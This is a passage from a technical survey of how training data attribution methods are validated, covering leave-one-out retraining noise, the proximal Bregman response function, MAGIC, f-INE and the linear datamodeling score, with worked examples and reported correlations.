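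Leftover noise in the averages could explain part of this failure. Among pairs with a p-value of at most 0.05 for the LOO effect, the correlations rose but stayed weak, so on these networks the methods seem to miss real effects as well as noisy ones. However, for every method except Grad-Cos, the spread of scores across models tracked the spread of the LOO effects. Recomputing scores under a few seeds may therefore show a user which attributions not to trust, without deleting any training examples.

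### A score can be too steady

On MNIST3 with random starting weights, the mean p-value was 0.003 for Grad-Cos and 0.331 for the LOO effect it is supposed to estimate. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfident and warn against methods whose estimates are unreasonably stable when the true effect varies.

A useless method can be stable. Ranking the training images by file name, for example, gives the same order under every seed but reveals nothing about the model. A good estimate of the average effect should also vary less across seeds than the LOO effect from a single run, but it should track that average, and Grad-Cos did not. Grad-Cos may instead measure something that hardly depends on the seed, such as how similarly almost any trained network represents two images.

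Stability also cannot show which of two stable methods is right when they disagree. Bouadi and colleagues compared rankings of training tasks for a model of tabular data across seeds and checkpoints. Their stability score was 0.85 for an influence function, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. They note that the influence function and TracIn can both be reproducible and still disagree about which tasks matter, because they define influence differently. The influence function's score also shows that influence rankings are not always as unstable as they were on MNIST and CoMNIST.

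### Sharing the seed

One way to remove the noise is to fix every random choice, including starting weights and data order, so that two training runs can differ only because of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom take this approach, which they call single-model attribution. The variance term in their error formula is then zero, so a perfect prediction becomes possible.

Their method, MAGIC, computes the influence function exactly by differentiating through the entire training run. They deleted a random 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones, repeating this for many random deletions. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions. Existing methods reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B.

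So a neural network's response to a small deletion can be very predictable once the noise is removed. The comparison somewhat disadvantages TRAK, which combines several models and is meant to predict their average behaviour. These correlations come from deleting 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, so they are not evidence about deleting a single image.

MAGIC also needs smooth training, in which a small change in an example's weight causes only a small change in the gradient MAGIC computes. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom say that finding a smooth version can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores cannot cover data used in those steps. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also reports that the validity of such attributions depends on the training recipe. MAGIC is further limited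 by the computation it needs, which for each test example is three to five times that of training the model.

Sharing the seed changes what is being predicted. The usual LOO test measures how a new model trained without z would behave, while single-model attribution predicts how this particular model would have behaved without z. The single-model prediction is the right one for explaining a decision that a deployed model has already made. An engineer choosing data for the next training run needs the average effect, because that run will probably have a different seed. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging perfect single-model predictions over seeds would perfectly predict the average, but that the average does not determine what happens in any one model.

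### Averaging over seeds

Sharing seeds also reduces the number of models needed to estimate an average effect. In the example at the start of this section, measuring an effect of 0.001 took 20,000 pairs of models with unrelated seeds. If the two models in each pair share a seed, and their losses correlate at 0.99 as a result, 200 pairs are enough.

*LoRIF*'s LOO test on GPT2-small, described in the previous section, combines the two ideas. It subtracts losses only between models with the same seed, then averages each passage's effect over the 50 seeds. *LoRIF*'s own method reached a correlation of 0.40, a much better result than Nguyen and colleagues found on their small image classifiers, although the models, data and methods all differ.

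The result of 0.40 is hard to judge because averaging over 50 seeds leaves some noise in the LOO effects, which limits how well even a perfect method can score. Correlating the averages from 25 of the seeds with those from the other 25 would show how much noise is left, but the published results do not include that check. The result also uses attribution scores averaged over 50 models, so a user who has trained only one model would probably get a worse match.

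### Testing only the consistent effects

Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing methods on low-noise pairs, where the training image has a consistent effect on the test image. Such pairs were rare but appeared in every experiment with convolutional networks. The vision transformer had practically none, and Nguyen and colleagues advise against using attribution at all in such cases.

A test on these pairs checks only whether a method gets the consistent effects right. Most training images have no consistent effect on a given prediction, and the test leaves them out. A method could therefore give many of them high scores, fill its explanations with irrelevant images, and still pass.

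Selecting pairs with a significance test can also mislead. At a threshold of 0.05, a well-calibrated test would flag about 6,750 of the 135,000 pairs in MNIST3 even if no image had any effect. The effects of the flagged pairs will tend to look larger than they are, because pairs whose measured effects are inflated by noise are more likely to pass the threshold. Measuring the selected pairs again with new seeds would fix both problems, but it would require more retraining.

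### Comparing whole distributions

An average can also hide differences that matter. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, consider two suspect training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by a full point but only in one training run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. Someone who will retrain once should probably remove the first, while someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

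Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore define influence as a change in the distribution of outputs over training runs. They can measure this as a change in the mean, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution must move to become the other. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the mean prediction most. Removing a second point shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A test based on average LOO effects would rank the second point too low. They also used influence functions to find MNIST images whose removal would reduce the variance of a network's output, and retraining confirmed the reduction.

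Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict such changes by training several models on the full data, estimating how each model's weights would shift without the example, and comparing the outputs before and after the shift. The prediction has to match only the spread of outputs that retraining produces, not any particular retrained model. On this view LOO retraining is "not broken, just noisy", and a low correlation is not by itself evidence against a method.

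They report that common attribution methods approximate the LOO distribution well. This is easy to do for a single deletion, because removing one example from a large dataset hardly changes the distribution, and a method that predicted no change would also come close. Their test with a group of deletions is more convincing. On a concrete-strength dataset, the outputs of retrained models were closer to the predicted distribution than to the original one.

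Panda and colleagues turn influence into a guessing game. Someone sees a result from a model, such as its loss on a test example, and must guess whether the training data included z. The easier it is to guess correctly, the more influential z is. A guesser can make two kinds of error, a false alarm (deciding that z was missing when it was there) and a miss, and can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. If α is the rate of false alarms and β the rate of misses, the score is

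μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The score is the distance between two bell curves, one for models trained with z and one for models trained without it, in units of their standard deviation. If the guesser allows 5% false alarms, a μ of 1 means noticing the absence of z 26% of the time, and a μ of 3 means noticing it 91% of the time. The bell curve is an approximation that Panda and colleagues justify by the many small steps in a training run, much as sums of many small random terms tend towards a bell curve. It lets them rank all examples by a single number, which arbitrary distributions would not allow.

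Measuring μ directly would require retraining the model hundreds of times, so the f-INE algorithm estimates it from one training run. After each epoch, it takes a random batch with z added and another without z, and computes the dot product of each batch's gradient with the test gradient. It treats the values collected over the epochs as samples from the two distributions. To make the samples less dependent on each other, it also trains a second model and subtracts that model's values.

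In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds, f-INE scores varied 64% less between seeds, relative to their size, than scores from LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. When 50 instructions biased against Joe Biden were hidden in the training data, the top fifth of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of them, compared with 44% for LESS.

The shortcut weakens the link to retraining because both sets of values come from models trained on z. The samples also come from different points in one run, and variation during a run may differ from variation between seeds. Validating f-INE therefore requires comparing its μ with the value from models retrained without z. A low spread between seeds is not enough, just as it was not enough for Grad-Cos.

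## Other reference values: continued training and the proximal Bregman response

An influence score comes from one trained model, and its formula describes how the loss behaves close to that model's weights. Retraining can end at quite different weights. The two may therefore disagree even without training noise, because the score estimates the result of some other experiment. There are three obvious candidates:

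- a cold start, which trains again from the original random weights without the example
- a warm start, which continues training from the learned weights without the example, the shortcut that Koh and Liang and Basu and colleagues used
- a small change to the finished model, which raises its loss on the example and holds the rest of its behaviour in place

The three reference values are nearly the same for a model whose loss has a single minimum, such as logistic regression with weight decay, but they can differ a lot for a neural network.

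Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and two training examples. The loss is (a + b − 2)² on the first example and (b − 2)² on the second. Training from a = b = 0 ends at a = 0 and b = 2, where both losses are zero. With the second example deleted, every point where a + b = 2 is a minimum. A warm start begins at one of these points, so the weights don't move. A cold start moves both weights equally and ends at a = b = 1. If the loss on a test example is a², the effect of the deletion is 0 from a warm start and 1 from a cold start. The influence score matches the warm start's 0, because the deleted example has no gradient at the learned weights.

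### Five steps from retraining to an influence score

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between cold-start retraining and the influence function into five parts. They began with the cold-start model and changed one thing at a time:

1. Start from the learned weights instead of the original ones. The resulting change in the model is the warm-start gap.
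2. Add a penalty for moving away from the learned weights. This is the proximity gap. Damping has the same effect, because adding λ to the diagonal of the Hessian is equivalent to adding λ/2 times the squared distance from the learned weights to the loss.
3. Replace the training labels with the trained model's own predictions. This is the non-convergence gap. Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so further training changes them even when nothing is missing from the data. With its own predictions as targets, the trained model is already at a minimum, and only the deletion can move it.
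4. Replace the network's outputs with straight-line approximations around the learned weights, and the loss with a quadratic one. This adds the linearisation error.
5. Solve the simplified problem approximately. Its exact solution is the damped influence function, which Bae and colleagues estimated with LiSSA, an algorithm that approaches the answer over many iterations. This adds the solver error.

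They call the first three "gaps" because each is the difference between the results of two experiments, either of which someone could reasonably want to predict. The last two are errors in the ordinary sense.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The model that results from the first three changes is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Its weights θ minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

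where θₛ are the learned weights and L(z, θ) is the loss on the deleted example z.

The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to what they were. D is a Bregman divergence. If the trained model's output for an example was yₛ and the new output is y, then

D = L(y) − L(yₛ) − L′(yₛ)(y − yₛ)

This is the height of the loss curve at y above its tangent line at yₛ. It is zero when the output has not changed, and it is never negative for the usual losses. For squared error, it is (y − yₛ)².

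The second term has a minus sign, so minimising it raises the loss on z. The factor 1/N is the weight that z had in the average training loss. The third term is the penalty that corresponds to damping.

The mean fitted to 2, 4 and 9 shows how the PBRF differs from retraining. Suppose λ is zero and training stopped early, at 4 instead of 5, so the loss for a test value of 8 is 16. The table shows how much each procedure changes this loss. The warm starts run until they reach a minimum.

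| Deleted value | Warm start | Warm start, minus the effect of longer training | PBRF | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +9 | +16 | +26.25 | +13.33 |
| 2 | −13.75 | −6.75 | −7 | −5.33 |
| 4 | −9.75 | −2.75 | 0 | 0 |

Longer training on all three values would move the model to 5 and lower the test loss by 7, even with nothing deleted. Subtracting this change of −7 from the warm-start results gives the true LOO effects from the earlier example. The PBRF also excludes the effect of longer training, but it does not recover those LOO effects. The unfinished model already predicts 4, so raising the loss on the training value 4 does not push it in either direction, and both the PBRF and the influence score are zero. If training had reached 5, the PBRF would match retraining exactly.

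### How large the gaps are

For each model, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. The cold-start runs used the original starting weights and batch order, and lasted 1.5 times the original number of epochs. The warm-start and PBRF runs started from the learned weights and lasted half the original number. The table gives the size of each part for some of their models, measured as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data. The multilayer perceptron is a fully connected network with two hidden layers, and Fashion-MNIST contains clothing images.

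| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

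The three gaps are far larger than the two errors for every neural network, although the difference is smaller for the transformer. This does not show that influence scores predict the PBRF well, because deleting one example hardly changes the PBRF model, and an error of 0.002 could still be large compared with that change.

Bae and colleagues trained five networks on a tenth of MNIST and compared the changes in test loss predicted by the influence function with the changes under each procedure. The table gives Pearson correlations, with Spearman correlations in brackets.

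| Network | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.22 (0.35) | −0.55 (0.01) |
| LeNet | 0.93 (0.52) | 0.32 (0.25) | −0.19 (0.12) |
| AlexNet | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.51 (0.58) | −0.16 (−0.08) |
| VGG13 | 0.98 (0.77) | −0.28 (−0.51) | 0.45 (−0.07) |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 (0.76) | 0.02 (0.09) | 0.09 (−0.06) |

With 20 pairs, two unrelated lists give a correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in twenty, so most of the cold-start and warm-start values are compatible with no relationship. The −0.55 is not reliable evidence of a negative relationship, because the appendix gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison. The PBRF correlations are too high to be chance, but LeNet's Spearman correlation of 0.52 suggests that a few large effects account for much of its Pearson correlation of 0.93.

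Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are less fragile than Basu and colleagues argued, because the functions accurately estimate a quantity other than the effect of retraining. In their experiments with the multilayer perceptron, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and weight decay reduced every part of the discrepancy. Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error, while depth made no clear difference. Stronger damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap, so the influence function estimated its target more accurately, but that target was further from the effect of retraining.

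### Is the PBRF too easy to match?

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, object that the PBRF is "tailored specifically to be closer to influence functions". That description is fair, because each of the three changes Bae and colleagues made to cold-start retraining brings the PBRF closer to the influence formula. With those changes, only the local approximation and the solver can make the two disagree, and the approximation should be good for such a small deletion.

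One of their checks partly answers the objection, because it doesn't use the special objective. They continued training twice from the learned weights, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference in the weights. This corrects for longer training, as the third column of the toy table does. The Pearson correlation with influence scores rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.05 to 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST. The PBRF reached 0.98 and 0.91 on the same data. So longer training hides much of the agreement between influence scores and warm starts, but the PBRF's other features raise the correlation further.

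The PBRF is useful for testing a solver because it can show which version of the influence function computes the formula more accurately, even when every version has a correlation near zero with retraining and retraining can't distinguish them. Bae and colleagues' main experiments used the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that leaves out the part of the curvature that can be negative. When they switched to the ordinary Hessian, the Spearman correlation with the PBRF fell from 0.94 to 0.71 on a concrete-strength dataset. An engineer who saw such a drop after changing the code would know to check the curvature or the solver.

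But matching the PBRF does not show that a score predicts retraining, and we cannot use the PBRF to choose the damping λ, because λ is part of its definition. In the two-weight model from the first section, the influence score was −1.5 without damping and about +0.05 with λ = 10. Each score is correct for the PBRF with the same λ, at least for a small deletion, even though one means the training example is harmful and the other means it is helpful.

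Bae and colleagues argue that many uses of attribution do not require retraining effects, such as finding influential or mislabelled training examples and constructing data poisoning attacks, in which someone alters training data to change a model's behaviour. They gave 10% of the MNIST training images random labels and found that the 20% of images with the highest PBRF self-influence included more than 80% of the mislabelled ones. This supports using the PBRF to clean data. The case is weaker for someone who wants to delete documents and train a new model, because that person needs to know the effect of retraining. Poisoning is a doubtful example for the same reason if the victim trains from scratch on the altered data.

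### Further training from the final model

People who download a published model often have its final weights but not its training code or checkpoints, so they cannot repeat the original training run. Wei and colleagues argue that in this situation no experiment can measure how much an example contributed to the model. They propose measuring the model's sensitivity to the example instead, by continuing to train:

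reference value = average over ξ of [loss on t after further training without z − loss on t after further training on all the data]

Here ξ is the random order of the training examples. The subtraction adjusts for longer training, as in the toy table, and the average removes noise from the data order. Unlike the PBRF, this reference uses the ordinary training loss. It still requires the training data and a choice of optimiser and learning rate.

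Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 seeds in their experiments. They subtracted a small multiple of z's loss in every batch, instead of dropping z from its own batch, so that the result would depend less on which batch z was in. They also changed the adjustment, because subtracting the full-data result left an offset that was the same for every example but varied from epoch to epoch. For their main results, they instead subtracted the average over all the deletions. This makes each score relative to the other deleted examples, so a helpful example can get a negative score if the others are more helpful.

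They used small multilayer perceptrons on four tabular datasets, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and a BERT model fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews. For each, they deleted 50 or 100 random training examples and compared eight gradient-based methods with further training. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is like Pearson correlation but does not subtract the averages first, so a constant offset lowers it.

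Grad-Dot's agreement was among the closest at the start of further training and then declined. Influence functions computed with iterative solvers held steady or improved as training went on, but never matched as well as Grad-Dot did at its best. All the methods did much worse on CIFAR-10 and the film reviews than on the tabular data. Averaging over more seeds improved agreement, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20 seeds.

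Grad-Dot's early success is partly by construction, because the dot product estimates the effect of one small training step. Wei and colleagues also found that influence functions agreed better with further training as they increased the damping, and heavy damping makes an influence function close to Grad-Dot. The amount of further training therefore affects which method performs best. Wei and colleagues do not settle how much to use. Too little may produce an effect too small to measure, and after too much the result no longer describes the original model.

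This reference has the same main limit as the PBRF. On the two datasets where Wei and colleagues also retrained from scratch, the gradient-based scores were nearly uncorrelated with the LOO effects. Wei and colleagues support further training partly by showing that its scores also help to find mislabelled examples, but that is not evidence about retraining either. Further training also takes a lot of compute. Each run on BERT took about 12 minutes, so 50 deletions with 100 seeds each took about 1,000 GPU-hours.

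### Differentiating through the whole training run

A developer who can replay the original run has another option. MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, gives every training example a weight w, which is 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent. The final test loss is then a function of all these weights, and MAGIC computes its exact derivative:

1. Train the model, and save enough information to reconstruct its state at every step, including any running averages that the optimiser keeps.
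2. Compute the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final state.
3. Go back one step. Record how the weight of each example in that batch affected the test loss through that step, then convert the gradient into one for the previous state.
4. Repeat until the first step, and add up the amounts recorded for each example.

With the sign reversed, so that positive scores mark helpful examples, the prediction for deleting any set S is

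test loss without S = original test loss + sum of the scores in S

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one backward pass is enough for every possible S, because the derivative does not depend on which examples are deleted.

MAGIC avoids four of the five parts of the error in Bae and colleagues' analysis, leaving only the linearisation error. It needs no inverse Hessian, so it has no solver error or damping. It does not assume that training reached a minimum, and it traces the run back to the original starting weights. Its target is a cold-start retraining run with the same seed and data order. The linearisation error remains because deleting an example moves its weight all the way from 1 to 0.

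Bae and colleagues' cold-start runs also kept the starting weights and batch order, yet influence functions' predictions had near-zero correlations with the results. MAGIC's high correlations for 1% deletions show that a gradient-based estimate can predict such runs, at least for groups of examples. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that MAGIC's predicted losses were about the right size, whereas TRAK's and EK-FAC's were of the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's correlations fell as they deleted more data, up to 20%, which is expected of a linear approximation.

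Quirke and colleagues obtained a similar result with their own implementation. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on different subsets. MAGIC's predictions had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the retrained models' losses, compared with 0.39 for SOURCE and 0.26 for EK-FAC.

MAGIC is harder to use on long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* applied it to a language model with 86 million weights that learned arithmetic from scratch over 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% at each step back through the run, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Clipping the derivative kept the scores finite, but their correlations with retraining were 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, which is no better than chance with only 12 retrained models each.

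Scores for short stretches of training worked much better. On a larger model with 152 million weights, *MathaMAGICal* started from four checkpoints and scored only the next 100 steps after each. The median correlation was at least 0.99 for three of these windows and 0.86 for the fourth, which began as the model was starting to solve the test problems. An accurate score for a window shows the effect of removing the text from only those 100 steps.

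The rankings also did not carry over to other runs. When *MathaMAGICal* scored the same blocks of text with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. But worked examples and simple arithmetic facts had the strongest effects across runs. An engineer could therefore use these scores to choose which kinds of data to examine, but not to predict which individual passages will matter in the next run.

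### Where the error comes from

Other methods also follow the training run, but they use less compute than MAGIC and approximate more of the run. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the sources of error in one family of these methods.

Their reference value removes an example from a single update. They replay training up to step s, leave z out of that step's update, then continue with the original batches and measure the change in loss at the end. If training passes through the data several times, z stays in its other batches, so this is a smaller intervention than deleting z altogether. For plain gradient descent, the methods estimate the effect as

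η · g(t)ᵀ · (I − ηH) · … · (I − ηH) · g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient of z at step s, g(t) is the test gradient at the end of training, and I is the identity matrix. Each later step contributes one factor (I − ηH), with that step's learning rate η and Hessian H. These factors describe how later training shrinks or amplifies the original change. Replacing them all with I would leave something close to Grad-Dot.

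Deng and colleagues divide the error into three kinds. The formula may not match the actual training procedure, the straight-line approximation may be poor, and hardware may introduce rounding errors or other variation. They found that the hardware errors were relatively small.

The largest mismatch with the training procedure was the optimiser. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each weight's update separately. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared it and the gradient-descent formula with the reference value. The table gives Spearman correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

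| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

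The AdamW formula did better in every setting, but the relative improvements can be misleading. The largest, 500%, raised a correlation from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still too low for the ranking to be of much use.

The learning rate matters as much as the formula. A higher rate makes each step larger, which makes the straight-line approximation worse at every step. The number of remaining steps also matters, because the errors accumulate until the end of training. At all three learning rates in the MNIST experiments, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of the run, even where its scores for early batches were poor. A single correlation for the whole run can therefore hide a large difference in accuracy between early and late batches.

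Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each training example without retraining. On MNIST, the estimates had a Spearman correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error in the predicted weights. A user could use them to see which scores are likely to be wrong before trusting a ranking.

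## Retraining on random subsets: the linear datamodeling score

Training noise often hides the effect of deleting one training example, but is much less likely to hide the effect of deleting half the data. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) therefore uses models trained on many random subsets of the training data. It measures how well the attribution scores predict which subsets lead to better outputs on a test example.

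### Datamodels

The idea comes from Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), who treated attribution as an ordinary prediction problem in *Datamodels*. For a given test image, they tried to predict a network's output from nothing more than a list of the training images it had seen. Their formula, which they call a datamodel, is linear:

predicted output = θ₀ + sum of θᵢ over the training images i in the subset

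Each coefficient θᵢ is the attribution score of one training image. The output is the margin, the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. The margin rises as the prediction improves, so a positive coefficient means the image helps the prediction.

Fitting the coefficients for CIFAR-10 used 300,000 ResNet-9 networks, each trained on a random half of the training images. One network took 17 seconds to train on a single GPU, and a machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 a day. The same networks were used for all 10,000 test images.

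Each datamodel has 50,000 coefficients, so it can easily overfit. Ilyas and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. A datamodel fitted to 10,000 networks with the penalty predicted new outputs more accurately than one fitted to 300,000 networks without it.

They then tested the datamodels on new random halves, and trained 100 networks on each half to average out the training noise. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it pools all the test images. An easy image has a large margin whichever half the network is trained on, so a formula that always predicted each image's average margin could also reach a high correlation. Predicted and actual margins were also correlated within the individual images that Ilyas and colleagues plotted. The LDS avoids the pooling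 problem by computing a separate correlation for each test example.

### From fitting scores to testing them

Park and colleagues turned this procedure into a test. They take the scores from any attribution method and check how well sums of those scores predict the outputs of retrained models:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. Half the data is a common choice.
2. Train several models on each subset with different seeds, and average their outputs for each test example.
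3. For each test example, add up the scores of the training examples in each subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between these sums and the averaged outputs, across the subsets.
5. Average the correlations over the test examples.

The output must increase as the prediction improves, as the margin and the negative loss do. Otherwise, a good method gets a negative LDS.

Park and colleagues trained 500 models, using five seeds for each of 100 random halves of the training set, and evaluated them on 2,000 test examples. The same models can test any number of attribution methods, because the subsets do not depend on the attribution scores. The 2,000 test examples are not independent trials, because they share the same subsets and one unusual subset can affect all of them. Park and colleagues account for this by resampling the subsets when they compute confidence intervals.

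Adding up scores assumes that a training example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the training data. Park and colleagues point out that most attribution methods make this additivity assumption. Datamodels make it explicitly, and influence functions make it implicitly by using a linear approximation.

A datamodel should do very well on this test, because its scores are fitted to predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets. Park and colleagues describe datamodels as an "oracle" of sorts that takes too much computation for most uses. They report that TRAK matched the LDS of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. But TRAK has two advantages in this test over an influence function computed from one model trained on all the data. It computes its scores from models trained on random halves of the data, and it turns small scores into zeros using a threshold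 chosen to maximise the LDS on those models.

### A worked example

Suppose the training set has four examples, a, b, c and d, with scores of 5, 2, 1 and −3 for some test example. There are six ways to choose half of them.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Retrained output | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 7 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| a, c | 6 | 2 | 2.3 | 1 |
| b, c | 3 | 3 | 1.1 | 3 |
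| a, d | 2 | 4 | 0.9 | 4 |
| b, d | −1 | 5 | 0.4 | 6 |
| c, d | −2 | 6 | 0.5 | 5 |

Four of the ranks are wrong by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4. With six subsets and no ties, Spearman's ρ is

1 − 6 · 4 / (6 · (6² − 1)) = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886

Both mistakes occur because the method scores b above c, even though replacing b with c improved the output both times, from 2.0 to 2.3 and from 0.4 to 0.5. An LDS of 0.886 is excellent by published standards, yet the method ranks two of the four training examples in the wrong order.

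### How training noise lowers the score

Averaging over a few seeds leaves some training noise in the retrained outputs, and the noise formula from Vary and colleagues gives the effect on the LDS. As before, λ is the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the real effects. With R seeds per subset, the variance of the measured outputs is 1 + λ/R times what it would be without noise. The noise has nothing to do with the attribution scores, so it does not change their covariance with the outputs. It only increases the denominator of the correlation:

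observed Pearson correlation = true Pearson correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

A perfect method has a true correlation of 1. On CIFAR-10, where the median λ over test images was 3.43, its observed correlation would be 1/√(1 + 3.43/5) = 0.77 with five seeds and 0.48 with one. The table applies the formula to all three of Vary and colleagues' settings. The BERT model's task, QNLI, is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

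| Model and data | λ | Perfect method, 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

On a single benchmark, the noise lowers every method's correlation by the same factor, so it does not favour one method over another. But it can distort comparisons between benchmarks or papers. A method with a true correlation of 0.60 on CIFAR-10 would get 0.46 in a paper that used five seeds and 0.55 in one that used twenty.

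The obvious remedy is to use more seeds, but with a fixed number of training runs this means fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it:

1. Train at least two models on each subset.
2. Compute the variance between models trained on the same subset, and average it over the subsets. This estimates the noise variance.
3. Divide the noise variance by R and subtract it from the variance of the averaged outputs.
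4. Recompute the correlation with this smaller variance.

They prove that the error of the corrected estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the total number of training runs. For plain averaging, with the best split between seeds and subsets, their bound shrinks only as 1/N^(1/3). By these bounds, halving the error takes four times as many runs with the correction and eight times as many without it. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate from two seeds was closer to the noise-free score than the uncorrected estimate from twenty.

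To compare a new method with published five-seed results, Vary and colleagues estimate the noise-free correlation from two seeds, then divide it by √(1 + λ/5) to account for the noise that remains with five seeds. In their experiments, this was as accurate as training with five seeds and needed 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer runs.

### Converting Pearson to Spearman

The noise formula applies to Pearson correlation, while the LDS uses Spearman. Vary and colleagues convert between the two with

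Spearman = (6/π) · arcsin(Pearson/2)

This makes a perfect method's five-seed result on CIFAR-10 about 0.75 instead of 0.77, and its one-seed result 0.46 instead of 0.48.

The conversion is exact if the sums of scores and the average outputs together follow a two-dimensional bell curve. This is plausible when thousands of training examples each contribute a little. The assumption would fail if one training example determined the output, because the outputs would form two clusters, one for subsets that include the example and one for subsets that omit it.

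Across 220 combinations of dataset, attribution method, and number of seeds and models, the measured difference between Spearman and Pearson stayed within 0.006 of the value expected under a normal distribution. The fit was worst for GPT-2, whose outputs looked less normally distributed as Vary and colleagues averaged over more seeds. Averaging removes noise, so the mismatch probably comes from real effects of the data. The conversion is good enough for these benchmarks, but a new benchmark would need its own check.

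### Too few subsets, too few models

Spearman correlation computed from a small number of subsets is also biased. With M subsets, its average value is

true Spearman − 3 · (true Spearman − τ) / (M + 1)

where τ is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of subsets that the method puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Kendall's tau is usually closer to zero than Spearman's ρ, so the LDS comes out too low. If the true value is 0.40 and the data follow a bell curve, τ is about 0.27. Ten subsets would then give 0.37 on average, and 100 would give just under 0.40.

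The bias is small with 100 subsets, but averaging over 2,000 test examples does not remove it, although it removes much of the random error. Vary and colleagues correct it with a formula from 1948:

corrected Spearman = ((M + 1) · Spearman − 3τ) / (M − 2)

The correction is right on average but can be far off in a single case. For example, the six subsets in the worked example could be a random sample from a much larger collection. The method orders 13 of their 15 pairs correctly and 2 incorrectly, so τ is 11/15. The corrected value is (7 · 0.886 − 3 · 0.733)/4 = 1, which is a perfect score even though the method ordered two pairs incorrectly.

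The correction works much better when scores are averaged over 2,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, the corrected score from 32 subsets was as accurate as the ordinary score from 96, and four subsets brought the typical error down to 3.2%. Those four subsets still required training 160 models, because the outputs were averaged over 40 seeds per subset. Vary and colleagues found similar gains from the correction with five seeds per subset.

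The attribution scores contain noise too, and averaging scores from several models reduces it. Vary and colleagues forecast the benefit without training all the models. If c is the noise ratio for the scores, then going from K models to E models changes the correlation to

correlation with K models · √((1 + c/K) / (1 + c/E))

They estimate c from the differences between models' scores, because subtracting removes whatever the scores have in common. Forecasts from two models were within 0.008 of the measured result on all three datasets, except for TRAK on CIFAR-10, where scores from single models were so noisy that the forecast needed five models.

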